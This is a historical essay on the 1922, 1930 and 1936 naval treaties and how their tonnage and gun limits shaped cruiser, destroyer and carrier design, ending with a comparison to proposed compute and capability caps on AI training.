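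Naval Gazing has a simpler explanation, that both countries were developing new types of ship between a destroyer and a cruiser. They were building such ships, but Fanning's account of the talks puts much more weight on the rivalry between the two countries.

The three remaining powers protected themselves with Article 21, later known as the escalator clause. If a country outside Part III built enough to threaten one of them, the threatened power could raise its own totals after telling the other two how much it needed and why. The other two could then increase theirs in proportion. Britain had the most obvious use for this, since it faced two navies in the Mediterranean that Part III did not limit. The 1922 limits on the size and guns of each ship still applied to all five powers.

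### The reaction in Japan

Japan's government wanted a treaty more than its navy did. In March 1929 a navy committee named the United States and Britain as Japan's main enemies and suggested abandoning the Washington limits. Hamaguchi Osachi, who became prime minister that July, was preparing to return Japan to the gold standard. He needed Western loans, which an arms agreement would help him get.

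The settlement came out of private talks between David Reed, an American senator, and Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London. Japan got almost exactly 70 per cent of the American tonnage overall, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, the ships its admirals cared about most. To soften this, the Americans agreed not to complete their sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Until the sixteenth was completed, Japan's 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers would be 72 per cent of the American 150,000. The last two ships would be completed after the treaty had expired.

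The cabinet accepted these terms over the objection of Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff (not the Katō who had negotiated at Washington). Katō appealed directly to the emperor, as the Japanese constitution allowed the military to do, and then resigned in June 1930. The opposition party accused the cabinet of usurping the emperor's right to command the armed forces. Hamaguchi won ratification in October, but in November a young nationalist shot him at Tokyo Station, and he died the following August.

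Admirals in the other two countries disliked the treaty as well. Every member of the General Board testified against it in the Senate. Pratt had accepted Japan's higher ratio because he expected Congress to refuse the money to build up to 5:5:3 by 1936. Braisted thinks the US Navy gained most from the treaty's halt to Japanese heavy cruiser construction, since Japan had more modern cruisers in service in 1930. Katō's supporters could have used the same halt as an argument against signing, because the United States still had eight heavy cruisers to lay down.

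## Building to other limits: light cruisers, destroyers and small carriers

The London treaty of 1930 kept the limit of 10,000 tons for each light cruiser but also capped each navy's total light cruiser tonnage, so building bigger ships meant building fewer. If cruisers had grown to the limit in the 1920s only because total tonnage was uncapped, the new light cruisers should have been smaller. Britain's were at first, but Japan's and America's were not, and by the end of 1934 Britain was building large ones too.

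### Britain's small cruisers

Britain cancelled its next 8-inch cruiser and in September 1930 instead laid down *Leander*, which had eight 6-inch guns on about 7,250 tons. The designers had first aimed for 6,500 tons and had in mind the German *Leipzig*, a cruiser of about 6,700 tons with nine 5.9-inch guns. The *Arethusa* class that followed was smaller still, with six guns on 5,400 tons.

The cap on total tonnage explains much of the shrinking. The Spectator (1929) reported that Britain would be content with 15 cruisers of about 10,000 tons and 35 of about 6,500. Those 35 would total 227,500 tons, but the treaty allowed the British Empire only 192,200 tons of light cruisers, or about 5,500 tons per ship. For a while, old, small cruisers left room for some bigger ones, but Britain had to replace the old ones too.

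Article 20 of the treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces, also limited Britain to completing 91,000 tons of new cruisers before the end of 1936, apart from ships already under construction. The table divides that tonnage among the light cruisers the British and American navies designed in these years.

| Type | Tons | 6-inch guns | Ships from 91,000 tons | Guns in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arethusa* | 5,400 | 6 | 16 | 96 |
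| *Leander* | 7,250 | 8 | 12 | 96 |
| British Town class | 9,000 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| American *Brooklyn* | 10,000 | 15 | 9 | 135 |

A cruiser of any size needs a bridge, gun-control equipment and engines for more than 30 knots, and these take up a smaller share of a bigger ship. That is why nine *Brooklyns* would carry 40 per cent more guns than sixteen *Arethusas*. But sixteen ships can patrol more places at once than nine, and six guns are usually enough against an armed merchant ship. The limit on total tonnage therefore gave a navy with 80,000 miles of sea routes to patrol a good reason to build small cruisers.

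The same total gave the US Navy little reason to do so. Manila is about 4,800 nautical miles from Hawaii, so a round trip was about 9,600. The *Brooklyns* could steam about 10,000 miles at 15 knots without refuelling. A cruiser with a range of 7,000 miles could reach the Philippines but would have to refuel to return, and in a war with Japan it might not find oil, so two such ships could not replace one that could make the round trip.

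The Americans got fewer ships as a result. Their ten old *Omaha*s took up about half of their 143,500-ton allowance for light cruisers, leaving roughly 73,000 tons. That was enough for ten *Leander*s or seven ships of 10,000 tons, and the Navy ordered seven *Brooklyn*s in 1933 and 1934.

### *Mogami*, *Brooklyn* and the Towns

Japan laid down *Mogami* and a sister ship in the last months of 1931. Each had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre the treaty allowed a light cruiser, and a speed of 37 knots. Japan declared each at 8,500 tons. When naval intelligence gave Britain's Director of Naval Construction that figure in 1935, he said, "They must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying."

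Japan designed its Mogami-class light cruisers to displace 9,500 tons, but they came to about 11,000. To save weight, the builders had welded the hulls and used aluminium above the deck, and the welds cracked when the ships fired their guns. The ships were also top-heavy, so the navy had to widen their hulls, which slowed them by two knots.

Understating a ship's tonnage let a navy build a better ship under the 1922 rules, and under a limit on total tonnage it also left more of the allowance for other ships. Japan counted its four *Mogamis* as 34,000 tons of its light-cruiser allowance, but they actually displaced about 44,000. The difference was about a tenth of the allowance.

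The designers had also planned the turrets so that the navy could later replace the triple 6.1-inch mountings with twin 8-inch ones. From 1939 the navy did this, turning four light cruisers into heavy cruisers with ten 8-inch guns each. No treaty bound Japan by then, so the change broke no rule. But the 1930 treaty had separated light cruisers from heavy ones only by their guns, which are much easier to change than a hull.

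American designers had started work on a 10,000-ton ship with 6-inch guns in 1930, before *Mogami*. They wanted the speed and range of the heavy cruisers, which largely determined its size. They chose fifteen guns to match *Mogami*, so rivalry with Japan explains the *Brooklyns'* armament better than their tonnage.

The British case is clearer because the minister responsible explained it at the time. Sir Bolton Eyres-Monsell, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the House of Commons on 14 November 1933 that Britain had built small cruisers "in the hope that other nations would follow our lead" (Hansard, 1933). In July 1932 Britain had also proposed a limit of 7,000 tons for future cruisers at the Geneva disarmament conference. Neither attempt had worked. Japan was planning six of its 8,500-ton ships and the United States had announced four of 10,000 tons, all with fifteen guns. Monsell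 acknowledged that both countries were fully entitled to build them.

He therefore changed that year's programme. Britain had planned one *Leander* and three *Arethusas*, which came to 23,450 tons and 26 guns. It would now build one *Arethusa* and two ships of a new twelve-gun type of about 9,000 tons each, which came to about 23,200 tons and 30 guns. The tonnage total still constrained Britain, which had to give up a ship to get the larger ones, but it no longer determined the size of the ships.

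*The British Navy* (1933), an editorial in the Otago Daily Times, accepted the decision with regret, since Britain needed many cruisers and large ones did not suit it. It also claimed that, at the present rate of building, Britain would still be below its quota when the treaty expired. If so, both money and the treaty were holding Britain back. But old ships were using up much of the allowance. In February 1936 the chief American negotiator reported that the Admiralty was planning to scrap cruisers to get down to 339,000 tons by the end of the year (Davis, 1936, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*).

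To save some of its older ships, the Admiralty planned to replace the 7.5-inch guns on three *Hawkins*-class cruisers with guns smaller than 6 inches, so that the ships would count as light cruisers. Japan would cross the same gun-size limit in the opposite direction with *Mogami*.

Britain had also asked Washington to put off laying down any 6-inch cruiser larger than existing ones while the disarmament conference continued. The State Department refused, according to Papers Past's *Naval Dispute*, which attributed the disagreement to Britain's many naval bases and the Americans' need for range. Britain went on to build ten Town-class cruisers. It designed the last two, *Edinburgh* and *Belfast*, for the full 10,000 tons and laid them down in December 1936.

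### France, which had no total

France had not accepted the 1930 totals, so its light cruisers still fell under the 1922 rules, which set a maximum of 10,000 tons per ship and no limit on numbers. France had built *Duquesne* and *Suffren* under those rules. It now built the *La Galissonnière* class, six ships of 7,600 tons with nine 6-inch guns and side armour about four inches thick.

The most likely explanation is that France was building against Italy, whose light cruisers had grown from about 5,100 tons to about 7,000 and carried eight 6-inch guns behind thinner armour. A French ship could outmatch them at 7,600 tons, and the Mediterranean required less range than the Pacific. France and Italy had also each built seven 8-inch cruisers already, so neither needed its light cruisers to be the strongest ships it could send out. When Italy later built light cruisers close to 10,000 tons, France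 did not follow.

This is the best evidence against the idea that a per-ship limit is enough to make navies build up to it. France had the same limit as Japan and the United States, and it had no cap on total tonnage to discourage it from building 10,000-ton ships.

### The 8,000-ton limit of 1936

The powers met again in London to replace the 1922 and 1930 treaties, which would both expire at the end of 1936. Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States and left the conference when they refused. That ended any hope of new limits on fleet totals. In a telegram in the US State Department's files, Admiral Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, told the Americans that "quantitative limitation is gone forever". He expected to build 25 or more small cruisers over five or six years and thought it very important that larger ships should not outmatch them one by one.

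Without limits on total tonnage, a lower maximum size was the only way to protect such ships. In the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), the United States, Britain and France agreed that until 1943 they would lay down no light cruiser above 8,000 tons and no cruiser with guns above 6.1 inches. A signatory threatened by another country's cruisers could notify the other signatories and build up to 10,000 tons again.

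Britain designed its next large cruisers, the *Fiji* class, for 8,000 tons with the same twelve guns as the Towns. A post on a forum run by the IET, a British engineering institution, describes them as smaller versions of the Towns built to meet the new treaty. They came out about 500 tons too heavy. France planned its next cruiser, *De Grasse*, at 8,000 tons, 400 more than *La Galissonnière*.

The new limit made British designs smaller, because Britain had just laid down two 10,000-ton ships. French designs grew slightly, and an improved ship might have grown that much anyway. Britain also built well below the limit. Its *Dido* class, of about 5,500 tons with 5.25-inch guns, supplied many of the small cruisers that Chatfield wanted. The United States built no 8,000-ton cruisers. It built the 6,000-ton *Atlanta* class with 5-inch guns, and when war removed the limits it returned to the *Brooklyn*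 hull for its main wartime cruisers.

The negotiators had learned from 1922 that a limit on one type of ship could create a new type beside it. They worried that someone would build a ship above the cruiser limit but too small to be a real battleship, and call it a capital ship. To prevent this, Britain tentatively suggested a minimum of about 20,000 tons for capital ships, according to another US State Department telegram. The treaty set the minimum at 17,500 tons and required main guns of at least 10 inches. Naval Gazing gives the same explanation for the rule. The rule barred the 16,000-ton cruiser-killer that the critic of 1931 had expected the treaty cruisers to provoke.

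### Destroyers

The 1922 treaty limited destroyers only by its general cap of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. In the 1920s the French and Japanese used the lack of limits on smaller vessels to make up for their weaker battle fleets, according to Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*. French destroyers grew to more than 2,000 tons.

The 1930 treaty set several limits on destroyers for the three powers that accepted its tonnage totals. A destroyer could weigh no more than 1,850 tons and carry no gun above 5.1 inches. Each navy also had a limit on its total destroyer tonnage, and could use only 16 per cent of that tonnage for ships above 1,500 tons.

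The American share was 150,000 tons, and the 16 per cent allowed for the largest destroyers came to 24,000. The US Navy built thirteen destroyers at the maximum of 1,850 tons, 24,050 tons in all, and designed most of its others in these years for the next limit down, 1,500 tons. It therefore built to all three limits. Britain had the same 150,000 tons but wanted more ships from it, so its destroyers of the early 1930s mostly weighed 1,350 to 1,400 tons, below both size limits.

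Japan already had about two dozen destroyers of around 1,700 tons, more than twice as many as the 16 per cent rule would have let it build. The treaty let Japan keep them but barred it from building any more above 1,500 tons. Japan then put nearly the same armament on its next class, which displaced about 1,400 tons, and those ships proved dangerously top-heavy.

Article 8 exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from the tonnage totals. Japan designed torpedo boats to fit under that limit, with guns and torpedoes suited to a bigger ship. One of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in heavy weather in March 1934. The navy then checked the stability of its whole fleet and had to alter many ships.

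As the 1936 deadline for reaching the totals approached, Britain wanted to keep more old destroyers than the treaty allowed. The United States replied that Britain should use the escalator clause, and that the United States would then keep a proportionate excess (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*). Japan decided to keep extra destroyers and submarines too. A British diplomat told the American ambassador that his government was not very alarmed about the 15,598 tons of old submarines, though they equalled nearly a third of Japan's submarine allowance (Bingham, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*).

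### *Ryujo* and the 10,000-ton floor for carriers

In the 1922 treaty, a ship counted as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons. Japan could have 81,000 tons of carriers. Its two big ones, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, used 53,800 tons of that allowance by their declared weights, which left room for one more large ship. A carrier of 10,000 tons or less would use none of it.

Japan laid down *Ryujo* in November 1929 to take advantage of this. The designers planned a ship of about 7,900 tons with a light hull, no armour and a single hangar. Five months later the London treaty redefined an aircraft carrier as any ship designed specifically to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement", so *Ryujo* counted towards Japan's carrier tonnage limit.

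During construction, the navy also roughly doubled the planned number of aircraft, to 48, and the builders put a second hangar on top of the first. It may have reasoned that a carrier that used up the navy's tonnage allowance should carry as many aircraft as possible. But the hull was already narrow and shallow, and the extra height made *Ryujo* barely stable in rough seas. After *Tomozuru* capsized, the navy strengthened the keel and added ballast. It refitted the ship again after a typhoon in 1935, and by 1936 *Ryujo* displaced about 10,400 tons, above the limit it was meant to stay under.

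Treaty cruisers grew to the limit because larger ships were better, while *Ryujo* was kept small because a carrier above 10,000 tons would have used up part of a fixed allowance. Its designers accepted a worse ship to avoid that. Japan completed no other carrier of this kind, so nobody can say how many more would have followed.

### When designs gathered at a limit

Suppose a navy's total tonnage is fixed at *T*, and a ship of *s* tons is worth *v* to it. The navy can build *T/s* ships, worth *T × v/s* altogether, so it should choose the size at which *v/s*, the value per ton, is highest. If *v/s* is still rising when *s* reaches the per-ship limit, the navy will build to the limit even though it gets fewer ships.

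For the US Navy, *v* was close to zero for any ship that couldn't cross the Pacific, so *v/s* was highest near 10,000 tons. For the Royal Navy, a 5,400-ton cruiser was nearly as good as a 10,000-ton one on a quiet trade route, so *v/s* was highest for small ships. *Mogami* and the *Brooklyns* changed that calculation by making an *Arethusa* less likely to survive the ships it might meet. Britain's needs on the trade routes were the same in November 1933 as in 1930, but the likely opponent was larger. France did not face that change, and its cruisers stayed at 7,600 tons.

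A lower total tonnage might have kept more designs below the limit, but only where a smaller ship could do the job. Not every opening in the rules led to new ships. The 1930 treaty let each of the three navies fit landing decks to cruisers making up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. American designers sketched a ship that was half cruiser and half carrier, but the Navy never built it.

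## Whether the limits restrained cruiser building

Historians make three claims about the 1922 cruiser limit and often fail to distinguish them. Some say it caused a race in cruisers. Others say the treaty diverted an existing battleship race into cruisers. A third claim is that the limit held down the size of ships that would otherwise have grown past 10,000 tons.

These claims need different evidence. If the treaty caused a race, navies must have built more cruisers than they would have without it, and built them in response to one another. If it diverted a race from battleships to cruisers, governments should have put the tonnage and money they saved on battleships into cruisers. If it kept cruisers smaller, navies should have planned larger ones before 1922 or built them once the limit no longer bound them.

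### A race in cruisers

Joseph Maiolo, in *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order*, defines an arms race as intense military competition that no single participant can control. The cruiser programmes of the 1920s fit this definition poorly, because governments kept slowing them down. Britain cut its cruiser building in 1927 and again in 1929. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, explains that the British government expected either matching cuts abroad or lower limits at the next conference.

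The volume of building wasn't exceptional either. The five powers began 59 cruisers in the eight years between the treaties. Britain alone had begun about thirty in the five years before the First World War, though those ships were much smaller and Britain was then in a naval race with Germany.

Robert Gordon Kaufman, author of *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), doubts that building by one navy necessarily sets off building by another. In a passage quoted in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022), he observes that American building did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938, and that American restraint did not persuade Japan to hold back. This is good evidence that Japan was not simply reacting to American ships, but weaker evidence about the United States, which did react, though slowly. By 1927, according to the Marine officer Jon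 Hoffman, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction and the United States had 155,000. Congress approved fifteen more heavy cruisers in 1929.

Hall writes that in that year Britain and the United States were on the brink of a building race that would have taken their cruiser fleets well above the limits they accepted in 1930. The American figures do not support this. The ships that Congress had authorised would have given the United States about 300,000 tons of cruisers, less than the 323,500 tons the 1930 treaty allowed. Only the US Navy's original request for 25 new heavy cruisers would have far exceeded the treaty limit, by raising the total to about 400,000 tons, and that bill had already failed.

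In a 1958 essay on arms races, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that races in quantity, in which each side builds more of the weapons it already has, are more likely to end in war than races in quality, in which each side replaces its weapons with better ones. He reasoned that a race in quantity takes a growing share of each country's resources, so sooner or later a government has to settle or fight. In a race in quality, each major advance tends to put the two sides back near the same starting point, and the cost need not keep rising.

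The 1922 treaty capped the quality of each cruiser but not the number, which steered the competition towards numbers, the kind of race Huntington feared. Anglo-American relations reached their low point in 1927, in the dispute over Britain's claim to 70 cruisers, but the two governments then came to an agreement, an outcome Huntington had allowed for. Competition in quality also continued, as designers kept improving protection within 10,000 tons. But Hall judges that warships changed much more slowly between the wars than in the twenty years before 1914 or after 1945.

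### From battleships to cruisers

Costlow argues that limits on one kind of weapon move the competition to others, citing the treaty cruiser as an example. He quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who wrote that the conference had ensured "a substantial increase in the size and armament of one important class of ship". Michael Krepon argues similarly in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that the treaty "re-channeled" competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and he calls the pause in battleship building a fiction.

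After Britain laid down its two permitted battleships in December 1922, the three largest navies began no capital ships for fourteen years. It is harder to determine how much of their savings went into cruisers.

The table compares the new capital ships that Hughes proposed to cancel in November 1921 with the cruisers that the same navies laid down between the treaties. The first column comes from his opening speech and covers ships that were under construction or about to be. The second is the total declared tonnage of the cruisers.

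| Navy | New capital ships to be cancelled, 1921 (tons) | Cruisers laid down, 1922–30 (tons) | Cruisers as a share of capital ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 618,000 | 92,100 | 15% |
| British Empire | 172,000 | 144,600 | 84% |
| Japan | 289,100 | 126,300 | 44% |
| All three | 1,079,100 | 363,000 | 34% |

The comparison is rough because navies counted some fuel in the older figures, and the final treaty let each power keep or build a few of its new ships. But tonnage is a fair guide to cost here, because battleships and cruisers cost about the same per ton. *Nelson*, one of the two new British battleships, cost roughly £7.5 million for nearly 34,000 tons, or about £220 a ton. The Admiralty's estimate for a *Kent*-class cruiser came to £218 a ton.

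On these figures, cruisers replaced about a third of the cancelled tonnage, over a longer period than the battleships would have taken to build. The United States shifted very little of its effort to cruisers. Britain seems to have shifted most of its effort, but it had only just begun to replace its wartime battle fleet in 1921, so the first column understates what it gave up. Britain would also have needed new cruisers for its trade routes without the limits.

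Japan is the best example of diversion. Costlow quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who wrote that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. Japan also built many smaller ships. Hoffman counts 72 Japanese destroyers of post-war design in 1927, compared with 12 American ones.

If countries had simply shifted their competition from battleships to cruisers, naval budgets would have stayed high. Hoffman reports that American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level after the treaty and stayed near there until 1934. Comparing with a war year makes the fall look larger, and Congress had started cutting before the conference met. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that Prime Minister Takahashi Korekiyo told Japan's legislature that the conference would let the country reduce military spending and have a little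 left over.

Japan could hardly have kept up its battleship programme. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* puts Japan's naval budget at ¥85 million in 1915 and ¥484 million in 1921, when the navy took almost a third of national spending and the economy was shrinking. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, privately welcomed the conference as a chance to scrap a fleet plan that Japan could not complete.

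Costlow uses this episode to argue that arms control mostly ratifies decisions that governments have already made. That is hard to reconcile with his argument that the treaty diverted spending into cruisers. If governments were going to give up their battleships anyway, the money they spent on cruisers came from savings they would have made without the treaty, and the treaty diverted much less than he suggests. The two arguments are consistent only if the treaty determined what replaced the battleships, by making a 10,000-ton ship the largest that a navy could begin without waiting ten years.

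Aircraft carriers are a clearer case of diversion. In the years after 1922, the US Navy's General Board ranked battleship modernisation first among its building requests and carriers last. But the United States got two very large carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, because the treaty let it convert two unfinished battlecruisers. Hoffman doubts that the Navy would have built them without the treaty, and regards them as the forerunners of the fleet carriers that won the Pacific war.

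### Cruisers built without the limit

Cruisers had outgrown 10,000 tons once before. In the decade before 1910, navies raced to build armoured cruisers, which grew to nearly 15,000 tons with 9.2- or 10-inch guns. Battlecruisers followed. In 1920 the General Board favoured a new cruiser of 12,000 tons. Norman Friedman, a historian of warship design, argues in *U.S. Cruisers* that American planners had by then convinced themselves that a cruiser much below 10,000 tons was not worth building. On his account, the treaty confirmed a size that the Navy already considered close to the minimum.

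Cruisers grew again after the limits lapsed. The table compares the last full class of American treaty cruisers with later ships. All weights are approximate standard displacements.

| Class | First ship laid down | Tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Orleans* (United States) | 1930 | 10,000 | 9 × 8-inch |
| *Admiral Hipper* (Germany) | 1935 | 14,000 | 8 × 8-inch |
| *Baltimore* (United States) | 1941 | 13,600 | 9 × 8-inch |
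| *Alaska* (United States) | 1941 | 27,500 | 9 × 12-inch |
| *Des Moines* (United States) | 1945 | 17,000 | 9 × 8-inch, automatic |

*Baltimore* is the best comparison, because it carried the same number of 8-inch guns as *New Orleans* and was about as fast. The Navy used the extra 3,600 tons, an increase of more than a third, for thicker armour, a more stable hull and a stronger anti-aircraft battery. American designers had therefore been giving up things they wanted in order to stay at 10,000 tons.

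But *Baltimore* was also a wartime ship. Designers in 1940 knew what aircraft could do to warships, and Congress was no longer worried about cost. In the 1920s the Navy would have had to ask a reluctant Congress for 13,600-ton ships. At the 1924 cruisers' price of a little over $1,000 per ton, eight ships of that size would have cost about $110 million instead of $80 million. Congress might have paid for fewer ships, or for smaller ones.

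The other two American classes are less useful as evidence. *Des Moines* was so large mainly because of its automatic guns, which fired about three times as fast as the older ones and needed heavier turrets. The Navy wanted them after its night battles with Japanese ships in 1942 and 1943. *Alaska* was partly a response to the treaty cruisers. The Navy designed it to hunt enemy heavy cruisers, as well as a large Japanese cruiser that turned out not to exist. The critic of 1931 had expected the treaty type to provoke a ship like this, though he imagined one of 16,000 tons. *Alaska* is therefore as much evidence that the limit created pressure for bigger ships as that it held them back.

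Germany never signed the Washington treaty. The Versailles treaty limited its largest warships to 10,000 tons but did not limit their guns to 8 inches. From 1929 Germany used this freedom to build the "pocket battleships", with six 11-inch guns and a speed of about 28 knots. Hall calls them the ultimate treaty-evading cruiser. They are some evidence that the 8-inch limit shaped the Washington cruisers as much as the tonnage limit did, since Germany chose a very different ship when it had the same tonnage limit but no 8-inch gun limit.

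The *Hipper* class is a less independent case than it seems. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have 35 per cent of British tonnage, and Germany planned five heavy cruisers, the most that 35 per cent of Britain's 146,800 tons would allow at 10,000 tons each. It then built ships of 14,000 tons and declared them at 10,000. They carried the same guns as a *Kent* but weighed 40 per cent more. Germany used the total as a target for the number of ships, but the per-ship limit did not hold down their size.

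Other navies did not build bigger cruisers once they could. Britain's wartime cruisers mostly weighed between 5,500 and 9,000 tons and carried guns of 6 inches or less. Japan laid down the *Agano* class in 1940, at about 6,650 tons. Both countries needed ships quickly and had other uses for steel, so the war pushed them toward smaller cruisers as much as it pushed the United States toward bigger ones.

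The limit was too high for some navies and too low for others. It probably took 2,000 tons or more off the American cruisers of the 1920s and added nearly as much to the French ones, which had been 7,250 tons in 1922. The average size of a cruiser may not have changed much, but the differences between navies narrowed sharply.

Hall is more critical of the agreements of 1936 and after, which lowered the limit to 8,000 tons. He says they had no effect on what their signatories built, because they forbade only what nobody would or could do. But Britain's large cruisers shrank from 10,000 tons to 8,000 under the new limit. Britain had turned to larger cruisers in 1933 to match its rivals, and it cut their size only after the United States and France had accepted the same limit. This weakens the reply Hall could make, that Britain had always wanted smaller cruisers and had written the rule to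 suit itself.

### The missing control group

No navy of similar size and needs was outside the limit, so its effect can't be measured by comparison with one. The five signatories owned nearly all the world's modern warships, and Article XV stopped their shipyards from building anything bigger for foreign customers.

The closest evidence of what navies would have built without the limits comes from a few smaller ones that had not signed the treaties. In 1928 Spain laid down two cruisers based on a British treaty design, each of about 10,000 tons with eight 8-inch guns. Argentina bought two from Italy of about 6,800 tons, with 7.5-inch guns. In 1935 the Soviet Union began a class of about 7,900 tons with 7.1-inch guns. These navies had less money and shorter distances to cover than the signatories, so their ships don't show what the signatories would have built. The Spanish ships do show that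 a navy could end up at the limit by copying a design, without any obligation to observe it or any rival to match.

Comparing the same navies before and after 1922 is also difficult because too much else changed in those years. Maiolo attributes much of the restraint of the 1920s to the gold standard. Governments that tied their currencies to gold had to control their budgets strictly, which discouraged military spending. He finds it unsurprising that the one successful arms agreement limited the most expensive weapons of the day. On this explanation, governments would have built few battleships even without a treaty, and they built cruisers because those were cheap enough to afford.

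Hoffman similarly concludes, from the politics of the period, that neither the American nor the British navy would have been larger without the treaties. Congress had rejected President Wilson's request to double the 1916 building programme and had slowed work it had already approved, and the British Cabinet had stopped all construction in progress in August 1919.

Kaufman and Costlow reply that the treaties discouraged building. Congress expected each conference to lower the limits further, so it feared that money spent on new ships might be wasted. Hall finds the same reasoning in Britain, where the Treasury used every approaching conference as an argument against new ships. He adds that some officials wanted to leave some of the permitted tonnage unbuilt, since a ship built just before a war would be more useful than one that had aged in peacetime. For these reasons, he argues, Britain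 and the United States did not treat the 1930 totals as a target. Until 1934, both kept their cruiser, destroyer and submarine fleets at about the existing size, well below what the treaty allowed.

Both explanations fit the same low numbers, but the timing of later American plans is some evidence for Hoffman's. If the hope of further limits had held Congress and the President back, they should have built quickly once that hope died. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the system, yet according to Krepon, American plans in 1936 still did not aim to reach the full treaty tonnage until 1942. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in 1930, later blamed the delay on Congress, the President and the public, not the treaty. He was defending his own work, but the dates support his account.

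Historians can be more confident about the treaty's effect on the design of cruisers than about its effect on their number. Before 1922 the five navies were considering or building cruisers from under 3,000 tons to 12,000, with guns from 5.5 to 8 inches. By the late 1920s most of the cruisers they were laying down were 9,000 to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The gold standard and the public mood could explain a cheap fleet, but neither would lead five countries to the same tonnage and the same gun. France also went from 7,250 tons to 10,000 in fourteen months, which makes a slower cause such as the economy less likely. The number of cruisers did not change as abruptly, and each government kept revising it for its own reasons.

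### Japan's notice of December 1934

The 1922 treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any one power could end it for all by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. The 1930 treaty was already due to expire at the end of 1936. The powers met in London a year after Japan's notice, as the 1922 treaty required, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

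The 1930 cruiser terms contributed to this, mainly through Japanese politics. Hall calls Japan the only member of the system in which the treaties themselves had a significant political effect. The admirals' chief complaint was Japan's heavy cruiser allowance, which was 60 per cent of the American tonnage. The government secured the navy's acceptance of the London treaty by funding new ships. The building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships that the navy timed for completion in 1937, just after the limits would end.

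The Japanese admirals' resentment was older than the cruiser terms, however. Costlow repeats a story that on the day in 1921 when Japan accepted 60 per cent in capital ships, Katō Kanji, later the chief opponent of the London treaty, shouted through tears that war with America had begun. The per-ship limit played no visible part in the quarrel. The admirals objected to having fewer tons than the Americans, and had got round the 10,000-ton rule when it suited them. When they were free to build, they did not make larger cruisers their priority. The National Interest describes the *Yamato*-class battleships as their intended way out of the system.

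Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) distinguishes arms control that accompanies a settlement of political disputes from arms control that deals only with weapons. The Washington conference was the first type, because the powers also agreed to consult in a crisis over the Pacific, to respect China's territory and to build no new bases across much of the western Pacific. The 1930 talks dealt only with ships, and the cruiser totals did not address the dispute over Manchuria, which Japan's army seized the following year. By Goldman's distinction, the 1930 treaty was the weaker kind, even though it limited far more.

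Maurer and Maurer put more weight on American power. Japan accepted an inferior fleet in 1922 because its leaders thought they would lose a race. In the 1930s, with the United States in a depression and inclined to isolation, a new generation of Japanese officers decided that American industry would matter little if Washington lacked the will to use it. The Maurers' argument explains the timing of Japan's exit better than the cruiser ratio does, since the ratio was settled in 1930 and Japan stayed for four more years. It is also compatible with Maiolo's account of the Depression, in which Japan returned to the gold standard in January 1930, just as the world economy was failing, and the crisis discredited the politicians who had signed the London treaty.

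An article from the U.S. Naval Institute agrees with the historian Stephen Pelz that the failed conference of 1935–36 began the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor. At the time, few Americans were worried. The *Los Angeles Times* responded to Japan's departure with "So now for a naval race!" Katō Tomosaburō had warned in 1921 that Japan could not win such a race. By 1939, according to Hoffman, the United States had more warships under construction than Japan.

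## What a cap on AI would limit, and how it would be measured

The navies of the 1920s built cruisers to a limit their governments had signed. No governments have yet signed a limit on AI, so the cruiser limit can only be compared with proposed ones, which differ in what they would forbid and how it would be measured.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

A compute cap would ban training above a stated amount of computing, usually counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Drafters write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros and 10^25 is ten times as much. A capability cap would ban systems that can do certain kinds of tasks, or perform above a stated level, however little computing went into them. A developer that crosses a reporting threshold may still proceed but must meet requirements such as testing or disclosure.

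So far governments have put only reporting thresholds into law. Under the European Union's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may then train a model with ten times as much computation on the same terms. A bill in the US Senate, S. 2938, would use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which systems the government tests, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker.

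Another American bill contains both kinds of cap. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. This compute cap would be temporary, while the ban on superintelligence, a capability cap, would be permanent.

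A capability cap is hard to word. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard's account of the House bill describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A system that equalled people at many tasks but surpassed them at only a few would be illegal under the first description and legal under the second.

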